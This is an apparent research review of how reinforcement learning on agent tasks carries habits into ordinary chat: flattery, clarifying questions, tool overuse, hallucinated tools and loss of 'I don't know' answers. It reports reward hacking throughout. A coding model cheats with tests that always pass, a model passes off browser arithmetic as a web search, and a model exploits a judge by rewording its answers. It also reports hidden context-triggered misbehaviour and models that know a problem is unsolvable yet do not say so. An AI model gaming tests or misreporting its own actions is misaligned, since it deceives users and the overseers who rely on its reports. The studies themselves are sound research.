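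How far a habit spreads also depends on the model's earlier training. When a model learned flattery under one of three non-default prompts, its flattery rate was normally 20.7 points higher under that prompt than elsewhere, on average. The gap shrank to 7.4 points if the model had first learned an unrelated habit, mentioning goblins, under its default prompt. This first stage had also moved the model's internal states under the other prompts closer to those under the default. Developers usually train in several stages, so a test on a fresh model could underestimate how far a habit will spread in a real pipeline.

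In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model to give the same answers under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it did by default. When it then learned to cheat under that prompt, the cheating spread completely, with the gap falling from 18.5 points to about zero. For use of the word "goblin", the gap fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3. Closeness to the default is clearly not the only thing that affects how far a habit spreads. An odd word may be easier for a model to tie to one prompt than a general tendency.

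The same paper reports an experiment with RL on coding problems, where the model could cheat by writing a test that always passes. The model was trained under a system prompt that described it as a programmer. After training, it cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt, 41.8% under the default prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. A penalty on departures from its default behaviour cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The habit spread from one system prompt to others, but the experiment tested only coding problems, so it doesn't show whether the habit would also appear in conversation.

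Agent tasks differ from chat in more than the system prompt, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to contexts that build up over a conversation. If it does, training on agent tasks that begin with a generic assistant prompt would be more likely to spread habits to chat than training on tasks with a distinctive prompt.

### Habits that the training prompt asks for

The instructions in the training prompt also affect whether a habit spreads. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits and showed them on unrelated questions. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated questions in English once the instruction was removed, though still often in capitals. When the instruction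 was to capitalize instead, the model kept answering in Spanish but stopped capitalizing.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish replies likely, so training on Spanish examples does little to change the model's general behaviour. In one test of this idea, they taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Alice" then worked as an instruction to capitalize, which it had not done before.

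The growth equation suggests a similar effect in RL. If an instruction makes nearly every attempt show a habit, $\pi(1-\pi)$ is close to zero and there is little left to reinforce. The Nerdy prompt's instructions covered playful language but not creatures, so the creatures are more like the habit that spread in these experiments. Agent prompts often describe the job but include no instructions on how to write about it. If this account is right, a rewarded terse style would be more likely to spread to chat when the prompt has no instruction to be terse.

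Researchers disagree somewhat over whether the request itself keeps a habit from spreading. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that a fixed but irrelevant prompt can also keep a habit from appearing elsewhere, because the model learns to treat the prompt as a cue. Anthropic found a much smaller effect from irrelevant changes to the prompt when it trained models on code that cheats on tests. Both findings could be right if the size of the effect varies by task. In the RL experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a prompt that openly asked for cheating did not contain it well, and the cheating rate under other prompts still ranged from 23% to 45%.

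### Contained habits can return

Even when a habit seems confined to the setting where it was trained, other prompts may trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) explains that training can change a model's behaviour in general and can also tie a behaviour to features of the context, such as a code template. Common precautions, such as mixing in ordinary data, reduce the general change but may leave behaviour that appears only in those contexts, which a standard test won't find.

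Attempts to confine a habit to one setting are also imprecise. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine harmful advice by labelling it with an invented token. After further training on risky advice, the harmful behaviour could appear without the token, for example when the prompt mentioned a "quarantine mode". English synonyms for the token often triggered the behaviour too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

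Similar wording is a poor guide to which prompts will bring back a trained habit. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two Qwen models to write in capitals under a prompt that requested them, then tried many other prompts. They compared how often each prompt brought the capitals back with how closely the model's internal state resembled its state during training. The rank correlations were 0.90 and 0.92, compared with −0.24 and −0.19 for similarity between the prompts' texts. The study doesn't establish that the internal state causes the capitals to return. Because capitals are a harmless matter of style, the result is closer to conversational defaults than most work on contained habits.

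If agent habits behave the same way, a model could give a friendly answer to a question about basil but turn terse when someone pastes in an error message and asks what it means. Neither question needs a tool, but the second may put the model in a state much closer to the one it is in during agent work. A test of chat should therefore include both kinds of question and report the results separately.

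## Asking questions, acting unasked and calling tools in ordinary chat

Beam provides the most direct evidence that training on agent tasks can change a conversational default. After some of its tool-use training, the model asked questions in conversations that didn't need any.

### Beam's needless questions

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the change appeared in Beam's conversation teacher, which Reflection calls the alignment teacher. In part of its training, the teacher did jobs such as customer service, using tools to help simulated users who sometimes gave necessary details only when asked. The multi-turn tasks averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls.

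A model that guessed a missing booking reference would usually fail and, with no partial credit, score nothing, so it did better by asking. Reflection describes no penalty for asking too much in these tasks, so a model that asked three questions where one would do could probably still get full marks.

After this training, Reflection noticed unnecessary follow-up questions and requests for clarification in other conversational tasks. It added two graders to the reward for conversational quality. One penalized unnecessary content, including follow-up questions. The other penalized withholding content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering, or refusing without good reason.

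The graders' factors multiplied the existing reward. In a made-up example, an answer with a reward of 0.8 might get a factor of 0.75 for ending with a needless question, which would reduce its reward to 0.6. GRPO would then favour an equally good answer that left out the question and kept its 0.8. Reflection weighted each type of fault by how often human labels confirmed the grader's judgment, so a grader that often wrongly flagged useful questions as needless would have had little influence.

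The penalties reduced both follow-ups and clarifications, but Reflection gives no rates from before the tool-use training, after it or after the repair. It also reports no control run, and the teacher was being trained on many other things at the time. Still, the habit matches what the tool tasks rewarded, which suggests that it spread from those tasks rather than resulting from general damage to the model. The teacher's training also included plenty of ordinary conversation, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

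The fix could have made Beam ask too few clarifying questions. In this part of the training, Reflection cut each conversation down to the user's first message and compared Beam's single reply with another model's answer. Nobody could respond to a clarifying question, so even a useful one would tend to lose to a complete answer. Reflection doesn't report whether Beam still asks questions in chat when it should.

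### Training without anyone to ask

If rewarding questions makes a model ask too much, rewarding completion without a user should make it ask less and assume more. Suppose a request leaves out a detail, and the model makes eight attempts. Six guess the detail, and three of those guesses are right. The other two stop to ask. The GRPO advantages depend on whether anyone replies:

| Situation | Mean advantage of guessing | Mean advantage of asking |
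|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reply, so both attempts that ask fail | +0.26 | −0.77 |
| A user replies, and both attempts that ask then pass | −0.26 | +0.77 |

The request and the attempts are the same in both rows, but training favours opposite habits. According to the growth equation, the favoured habit would become more common on such tasks, but the equation doesn't cover unrelated chat turns.

Two papers report changes in the predicted direction within agent work. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) observed tool-using agents acting without confirmation after they were trained to serve people who describe their needs incompletely. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a customer who wanted to cancel two flight reservations and change a third. The original model produced 56 turns and got both required actions wrong.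 After RL, the model went straight to the reservations and made the correct calls.

That paper lists the loss of "redundant" summaries and confirmation steps as an improvement. Confirming a correct action only adds time on a benchmark with a known right answer, but a real customer about to lose a reservation might want the chance to object. This is a single example, and neither paper shows how the trained model behaves in ordinary chat.

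### Tests with missing information

Larger studies test whether agents ask for information missing from a task. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write vaguer versions of 500 descriptions of real software bugs. Agents could question a simulated user who had the full description, but without a prompt to interact, they almost never did.

The researchers then gave each agent either a complete or a vague description, along with one of three prompts. The mildest said that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. A good agent would ask about the vague descriptions and leave the complete ones alone:

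| Model | Asked when vague, mild prompt | Asked when complete, mild prompt | Asked when vague, strong prompt | Asked when complete, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |

Llama asked almost as readily about complete descriptions as about vague ones, so a high question rate alone is little evidence of good judgment. Qwen 3 Coder, which specializes in agentic coding, never asked. That fits the prediction, but Claude Sonnet 4 performs about as well on the standard version of these tasks and asked fairly selectively. A model can therefore have strong agent skills and still ask questions. The models also differ in far more than their agent training, so the comparison can't show why Qwen never asked.

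In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to interact with the user. Asking questions raised the share of vague tasks solved by up to 74% compared with working alone. Qwen asked about six questions per task, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4. But after the user told Qwen which files to change, it often still searched the code for them, as if following a fixed routine, so requiring such a model to ask questions doesn't ensure that it will use the answers.

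Newer models still had trouble when gaps in the information became apparent only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 coding and database tasks, then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, and its questions resolved only 14% of the gaps.

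The benchmark scores asking with a measure called Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of questions that address a real gap, and $R$ is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a $P$ of 0.08 and an $R$ of 0.8, so its score is only about 0.15.

Trinh and colleagues used RL to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and database work. Beam's habit of asking also carried over to new settings, where it did harm. One difference is that Ask-F1 penalizes needless questions during the agent tasks themselves. That may teach a model when to ask rather than just to ask more, but Trinh and colleagues didn't test the trained model in chat.

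Other attempts to train models to ask better questions also suggest that asking needn't make a model tiresome. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded models for knowing when and what to ask, and reports higher task success with shorter dialogues. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested a trained assistant with human participants. The assistant wrote 131 more tokens per round to the user but 1,551 fewer in its private reasoning, and its results came closer to the target.

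These studies either train models to ask questions or compare agents that have already been trained. None trains a model on agent tasks with nobody to ask, then compares how often it asks clarifying questions in unrelated chats before and after that training. Such an experiment would need both prompts where a question helps and prompts where it only delays the answer, because a drop in the total could mean that the model had become either reluctant to ask or better at judging when to ask.

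### When a question is worth asking

The right number of questions depends on the setting. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is right. If a question would settle the matter, it is worth asking when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{wrong}} > C_{\text{ask}}$$

where $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the cost of acting on a wrong guess and $C_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of asking. Suppose the model is 70% sure what someone means by a question about basil. A wrong guess wastes two minutes of their time, and a question costs them half a minute. The expected loss from guessing is 0.6 minutes, so asking is slightly better. Often the model can avoid the choice by answering the likeliest version and mentioning the other.

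Now suppose an agent starts a job at midnight and is just as unsure about a report's format. A wrong guess would mean an hour of rework, and the expected loss from guessing is 18 minutes. Asking could leave the job idle for eight hours, so the agent should guess and record its assumption. But never asking is a poor default even for unattended work. If a wrong guess could delete another customer's records, the loss might be far greater than a night's delay, and the agent should wait for an answer.

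Questions can also be more useful before a long job than in the middle of one. *IntentRL* (2026) trained an agent to question the user before it started a research report. When the limit on clarification was raised from three turns to nine, the agent uncovered 27% of the user's intentions, up from 14%, and the reports improved. But the share of questions that matched a real intention fell from 43% to 36%, and with a limit of 12 turns the reports got worse again. Nine turns may be reasonable before hours of research, but few people would tolerate them for advice about a plant.

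Some agents fail to ask for help because nothing in their context makes asking an obvious option. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, examined 19,371 runs by eight frontier models on coding tasks. In nearly every run that needed outside help, the agent had collected enough evidence to show it, yet in 34.0% the agent continued until it had used up its budget. Adding a tool for requesting help cut this to 6.7%. The models could evidently recognize many of these situations once they had a formal way to respond, but their requests often left out what they had already done and checked.

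This finding makes behavior in chat harder to predict, because a model can ask for help there without a special tool. If agent training has taught the model to associate asking with having a help tool, it might ask too little when the tool is absent. If the model has instead learned to stay silent when working unattended, ordinary conversation could be unaffected. Giving it the same chat questions with and without an unused help tool could distinguish these possibilities.

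### Needless tool calls

Using tools well also means knowing when not to use them. A reward based only on the outcome doesn't discourage needless calls, because a model that uses a calculator for 7 × 8 gets the same score as one that answers directly.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured tool overuse on grade-school math. They first found problems that each model solved at least half the time without tools, then made tools available. Models that had learned tool use through RL averaged 1.42 calls on these problems, compared with 0.86 for general open models. The gap is weak evidence about training because the models aren't matched. The RL-trained models alone ranged from 0.21 to 3.09 calls.

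The training runs provide better evidence. During RL that rewarded only correct answers, the number of turns with tool calls rose by 65%. Zeng and colleagues then tried a reward that also included efficiency, which cut these turns by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 61% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. So the reward caused at least part of the rise. This doesn't show that all agent training increases tool use, and the tool-free math training by Kong and colleagues reduced it.

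*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) finds that two existing methods for controlling tool use lose a lot of accuracy on hard tasks for each call they save. This is another reason to train a model to judge when it needs a tool, rather than give it a general instruction to use fewer tools.

The presence of a tool can change a model's answer. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models 500 questions that they could answer without help, once with no tool and once with a related but unnecessary one. With the tool, the share of questions they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although the model called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Having the tool available evidently made the models less likely to answer. Many chat products attach tools to every conversation, so users could meet this problem even with simple questions.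 The study didn't compare models before and after agent training, so it can't show whether that training made the effect stronger.

### Invented tools and unsupported claims

Removing the tool list doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may invent a tool. If someone asks for the current time in a distant town, the model might write a call to a function that doesn't exist, make up the result and report it as fact instead of saying that it has no clock.

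Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether tool training makes this more likely. They wrote requests based on 296 tools, each impossible to fulfil without its own tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on separate tool-use tasks, then tried two repairs:

| Model | Tool hallucinations with no tools | Tool hallucinations with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
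|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After RL with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus an instruction not to invent tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

This is close to the ideal before-and-after comparison, and the no-tools test, whose system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant.", resembles chat. The result with an irrelevant tool is harder to interpret because the system prompt told the reasoning model to think and then make function calls. Part of the 100% may come from following that instruction.

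Instruction-following scores gave little warning of this, with IFEval falling only from 62.4 to 59.8.

Yin and colleagues associate the increase with the reasoning step, since the increase was much smaller in the RL run without it. But that run also improved tool use much less, so the training may have had less effect on the model overall. In another experiment, RL on math problems without tools also increased hallucinated tool use, so agent training is not the only possible cause.

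These tests also didn't include chat unrelated to tools. Each request needed a tool, and some named the missing one. The tests show that training can make a model less likely to admit that it can't do something, but they don't show that it would claim to have checked a database when asked a question that needs no tool, such as one about basil. The rate of hallucinated tools also varies by model. Qwen3-8B hallucinated tools in only 4.1% of the no-tools tests with thinking mode off and 5.4% with it on.

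A different kind of tool training can prevent much of this. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) asked models to choose whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for more information, or say that they can't answer. When no tools were available, Llama 3.1 8B still chose the tool call in 67% of cases, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 21%. The researchers blame training data with many examples of calling tools and few of not calling them.

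They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model of their own. After ordinary SFT for tool use, it chose a nonexistent tool in 19% of cases. Adding examples of all the suitable responses to the SFT data cut that rate to 7.0%, but accuracy on real tool calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Preference training, which showed the model a right and a wrong response to each question, cut the rate to 1.2% and left accuracy at 62.5%.

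Preference training therefore did much less harm here than in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. This may be because Ross and colleagues used it before the habit was established, while Yin and colleagues started from a model that hallucinated tools 90% of the time. The tests also differed in difficulty, since choosing among four prepared responses is easier than writing one.

Reflection tried to stop the habit even earlier, while preparing conversations for SFT. It looked for requests that needed live data or an unavailable tool, and removed examples in which the model guessed instead of admitting the limitation. It doesn't report how much this helped.

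A related fault has appeared in everyday use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

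Williams and colleagues found the fault in 35.2 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns with GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800. Their data excluded OpenAI's coding product, so the fault wasn't limited to coding agents. Before looking at the real figures, they had used replayed conversations to forecast a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000. The forecast was too low, apparently because the replay didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough. Testing chat without tools would miss this fault, so researchers need to test chat both without tools and with the ones users actually have.

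## Checked answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A model with no tools can still give a false answer because it lacks the fact it was asked for. The honest reply is "I don't know", but most automatic checks score that reply the same as a wrong answer. Training on such checks could therefore make a model less likely to admit ignorance in chat.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

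In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A student who is only 10% sure should still guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

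Reflection used a reward with three levels to counter this in Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a correct answer to a factual question earns 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. If the model's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right, then

$$E[\text{answer}] = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p, \qquad E[\text{abstain}] = 0.5$$

Answering pays only when $p$ is above 50%. Under a right-or-wrong reward, abstaining earns 0, so answering pays whenever $p$ is above zero.

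GRPO turns these averages into training pressure. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, guessing in six and abstaining in two:

| Correct guesses | Reward | Mean advantage of guessing | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | Right or wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 0 of 6 | Three levels | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 2 of 6 | Right or wrong | +0.19 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 6 | Three levels | −0.10 | +0.30 |
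| 4 of 6 | Right or wrong | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| 4 of 6 | Three levels | +0.10 | −0.30 |

The right-or-wrong reward never favours abstaining. Guessing and abstaining earn the same reward on questions the model always gets wrong, so the pressure to guess comes from questions it sometimes gets right. The model could learn to guess on those and carry the habit over to questions it can't answer at all.

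Developers can change the 50% threshold by changing the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives Beam's threshold, while 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, gives 99%.

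### Abstention after training on checkable answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used RL to train four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two sets consisted of math problems with missing or contradictory information, and the third of questions about facts nobody knows, such as where all aliens are located. The researchers prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

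After RL, every model abstained less often on every set of questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of one set of math problems before RL and 8% after. The trained models abstained on 1% to 16% of the factual questions, although they had been trained only on math.

Some of the questions in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) are closer to ordinary chat. In one, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and counts a reply as an abstention if it admits ignorance, asks for the missing detail or points out a false assumption.

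Two reasoning models abstained less than the ordinary models they were built on, by an average of 24%. This is weak evidence about RL because one of them, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason through SFT on R1's outputs. Tülu 3 allows a better comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. SFT and preference tuning improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. RL with verifiable rewards, on math and checkable instructions, then reduced abstention. This comparison is close to ideal, but it has no control run and the RL didn't involve agent tasks.

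The clearest evidence that the reward itself matters comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*. They trained the same two models with GRPO under either a right-or-wrong reward or a three-level one, then tested them on four sets of factual questions without access to documents. The abstention rates below are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers:

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
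|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy, but it also replaced nearly all abstentions with guesses, most of them wrong. The three-level reward greatly reduced wrong answers, but it also led to fewer right ones. SFT on correct answers also eliminated abstention in both models, so the problem can arise whenever the training target is always an answer, not only in RL.

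### Results that point the other way

Some comparisons find that reasoning training reduces false answers. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models trained with SFT followed by RL generally hallucinate less on factual questions, while models trained with only one of the two usually hallucinate more. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, describes 12 pairs of models with and without reasoning training. In all four pairs that combined SFT with RL, the reasoning-trained model did better on both sets of factual questions, while in the three that used RL alone, it did worse on one of them.

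*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares pairs of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and reaches the opposite conclusion. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), treats the effect of complete training pipelines as unsettled. Comparing released models can't settle the question because their data, rewards and training methods all differ.

Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. When Wei and colleagues gave Llama retrieved documents, the right-or-wrong reward cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7% and its abstentions from 8.2% to 0.1%. The model had become better at finding answers but worse at admitting when it had none, so researchers could correctly report an improvement if they measured false answers or damage if they measured abstention.

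### Paying for abstention can backfire

If "I don't know" earns too much, a model may stop trying. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a rule for when this happens. Let $b$ be the reward for abstaining, $r$ the reward for a correct answer and $p$ the model's accuracy when it answers. Training should favour answering when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

They tested the rule on grade-school math with a small Qwen model that was right on 70% of the training problems it answered. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the model would do better by abstaining only if the reward for abstaining were above about 0.70. In every run where answering started with the higher expected reward, the model was still answering at the end. The model also kept answering in some runs where abstaining started with a slight advantage, because accuracy can rise during training before the habit of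 abstaining takes over.

The same rule may explain a failure in agent training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes search agents that earned a reward of 0.05 for declining to answer. When RL started from scratch, the agent learned to decline 99.9% of questions. An untrained agent that finds the right answer less than one time in 20 earns more by declining, so it never gets the practice that would make searching worthwhile.

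Changing the mix of questions didn't work well for these agents either. When the researchers added unanswerable questions to RL from scratch, the agent declined 52.2% of the time. When RL followed an SFT stage, the agent stayed overconfident. These are the only results here from training on agent tasks, and they suggest that such training can make a model abstain too much as well as too little.

The incentive shows which way training pushes a model, but not how far. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a factual answer earned full reward if it was correct or openly expressed uncertainty. After training, Qwen3-8B still attempted 44.8% of one set of questions, although by the rule above it should have stopped answering altogether. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*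 (2026) also finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

Shi and colleagues used a different fix. They replaced 10% of the math problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model on those only if it abstained. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B went from abstaining on 1% of the unanswerable factual questions to 94%, and the instruction-tuned version went from 9% to 99%. Accuracy on ordinary math fell by 5 points or less in most tests.

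This shows that a habit of abstaining can spread from math to other subjects, but not that the models had learned when to abstain. All the answerable test questions were math problems, so the factual test contained only unanswerable ones. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question, even one as easy as naming the capital of France, would have scored 100% on it.

### Beam's calibration training

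Reflection trained Beam for calibration, which here means answering when it can answer correctly and abstaining when it can't. It generated short factual questions, such as who invented "Two-Alarm Chili", from documents in Beam's pretraining data, and Beam had to answer from memory.

Beam rarely abstained at first, which left RL little to reinforce. Reflection therefore started with SFT on examples written by an earlier checkpoint of Beam, about two thirds of them abstentions and one third correct answers. The abstentions came from questions that checkpoint had never answered correctly, so the examples reflected what Beam itself knew rather than what another model knew.

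For RL, Reflection chose questions that produced mixed outcomes, as GRPO requires. The calibration questions made up only about 3% of the RL tasks for the alignment teacher, the model Reflection trained for conversation.

An earlier version of the reward had five levels and scored confident and hedged answers differently. The judge inferred confidence from phrasing, so the model learned to exploit the reward by changing how it worded its answers. Reflection switched to three levels and counted a hedged guess as an abstention. The company hoped this would also keep the model from refusing too much in other conversations, where a tentative answer is often more useful than none.

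Calibration also depended on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Before RL, Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. After RL, it did so for 12%. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar problem in two other models, whose abstention generally did not improve, or got worse, with more reasoning, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

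The fall from 41% to 12% is encouraging but hard to attribute precisely. The 41% was measured after the SFT examples had already taught Beam to abstain, so it doesn't describe an untrained model. Beam also abstained more often after RL, so the two percentages cover different questions. Reflection doesn't report a run that left out the calibration questions but kept the other 97% of the tasks.

### The gap between Beam's two teachers

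Reflection trained the alignment teacher and a separate agentic teacher from the same midtrained checkpoint, then tested both on AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the benchmark's index as

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The agentic teacher scored 0.2 and the alignment teacher 10.7. This difference alone is not enough to conclude that agent training damaged the model's honesty about what it knows.

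The scores alone can't show whether the agentic teacher guessed more or knew less. Reflection gives only the index for each teacher, and the same index can come from very different behaviour. These invented results show how the gap could arise with no difference in knowledge:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses more | 40.0% | 39.8% | 20.2% | 0.2 |
| Abstains more | 40.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% | 10.7 |

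A model that abstained on almost every question could also score 0.2. When Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have placed fourth.

Even if the agentic teacher did guess more, agent training may not have made it worse. The alignment teacher was trained on almost exactly what the benchmark measures, while the agentic teacher's RL had no such component. The alignment teacher's reward and the index both make answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and the benchmark's prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident.

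Reflection reports no score from before the two kinds of training, so we can't tell how much of the gap is damage from agent training and how much is missing calibration practice. If the shared starting point would have scored zero, agent training did no harm, whereas a score of 5 would mean it caused nearly half the gap. Beam rarely abstained at first, so there was probably little abstention for agent training to reduce, and missing calibration training more likely explains most of the gap. Testing an alignment teacher trained without the calibration questions would show how much those questions contributed.

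Strong agent skills don't rule out a good score. The final Beam model, which combines both teachers, scored 11.3 in the same comparison. Other open models show no clear relationship between agent skill and score. GLM-5.3 scores 61.0% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and 22.6 on the index, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 74.2% on DeepSWE but only 6.6 on the index.

### Whether a habit of checking makes a model more honest

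Agent training often rewards models for checking their work, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes. In the timetable task from the office-work experiment, for example, the model falsely reported compliance before training and truthfully reported it afterward. This is a kind of gain in honesty, though it occurred within agent work.

Bottman and Oblomkov ran a more controlled test, in which they gave a model logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The model could always claim that it did and receive a modest reward without proof. If the statement didn't follow, the honest answer earned a larger reward, but only when a program accepted the model's supporting evidence. A control version rewarded the honest answer at random, at the model's initial success rate.

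The rewards slightly favoured bluffing at first. In one set of experiments, with four runs for each reward, the model whose evidence was checked ended up answering honestly on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. With random rewards, honesty collapsed in all four runs. Checking helped because the model got better at producing valid evidence, so honest answers earned more reward.

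However, a model can detect a problem without reporting it. In some of the runs where honesty collapsed, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal states before RL could still recover the true answer from them after it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models often recognize internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same mismatch in text, where models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

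More checking may therefore do little for honesty in chat unless training also rewards the model for reporting its doubts. Beam's agentic teacher had extensive practice on tasks where checking helps, yet its index was close to zero. In a conversation without tools, the model can't run a test, so checking is often useful because it leads the model to add a caveat or abstain, and a right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for either.

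Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. Training evidently suppresses some abstention that a prompt can still bring out. Tests whose prompts invite abstention, such as AA-Omniscience and those used by Shi and colleagues, can therefore miss a change in the default. A direct test would ask ordinary factual questions before and after agent training, including some that the model can't answer, without suggesting that "I don't know" is acceptable.

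## Why explanations become denser and harder to read

In 2026 many people complained that AI assistants had started to write compressed prose full of technical terms and odd metaphors. Coding agents are known for this style, so agent training is an obvious possible cause, but not the only one.

### The style people call Claudish

The style is nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist interviewed for the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, built a translator for it. He found that many of the words already exist in technical fields. Claude stands out for how often it uses them and how much it packs into one short statement. Deng has noticed himself using one of the terms, "byte-identical".

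The table gives some examples with approximate plain versions. Deng mentions the first two. The third is from an instruction that Anthropic wrote to discourage such phrases, which *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, reproduces. The others come from a collection of model outputs by three linguists, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*

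| Claudish | Plain English |
|---|---|
| gated on | happens only if |
| load-bearing | essential, because other things depend on it |
| a dial worth turning | a parameter worth varying |
| calendar it | put it in your calendar |
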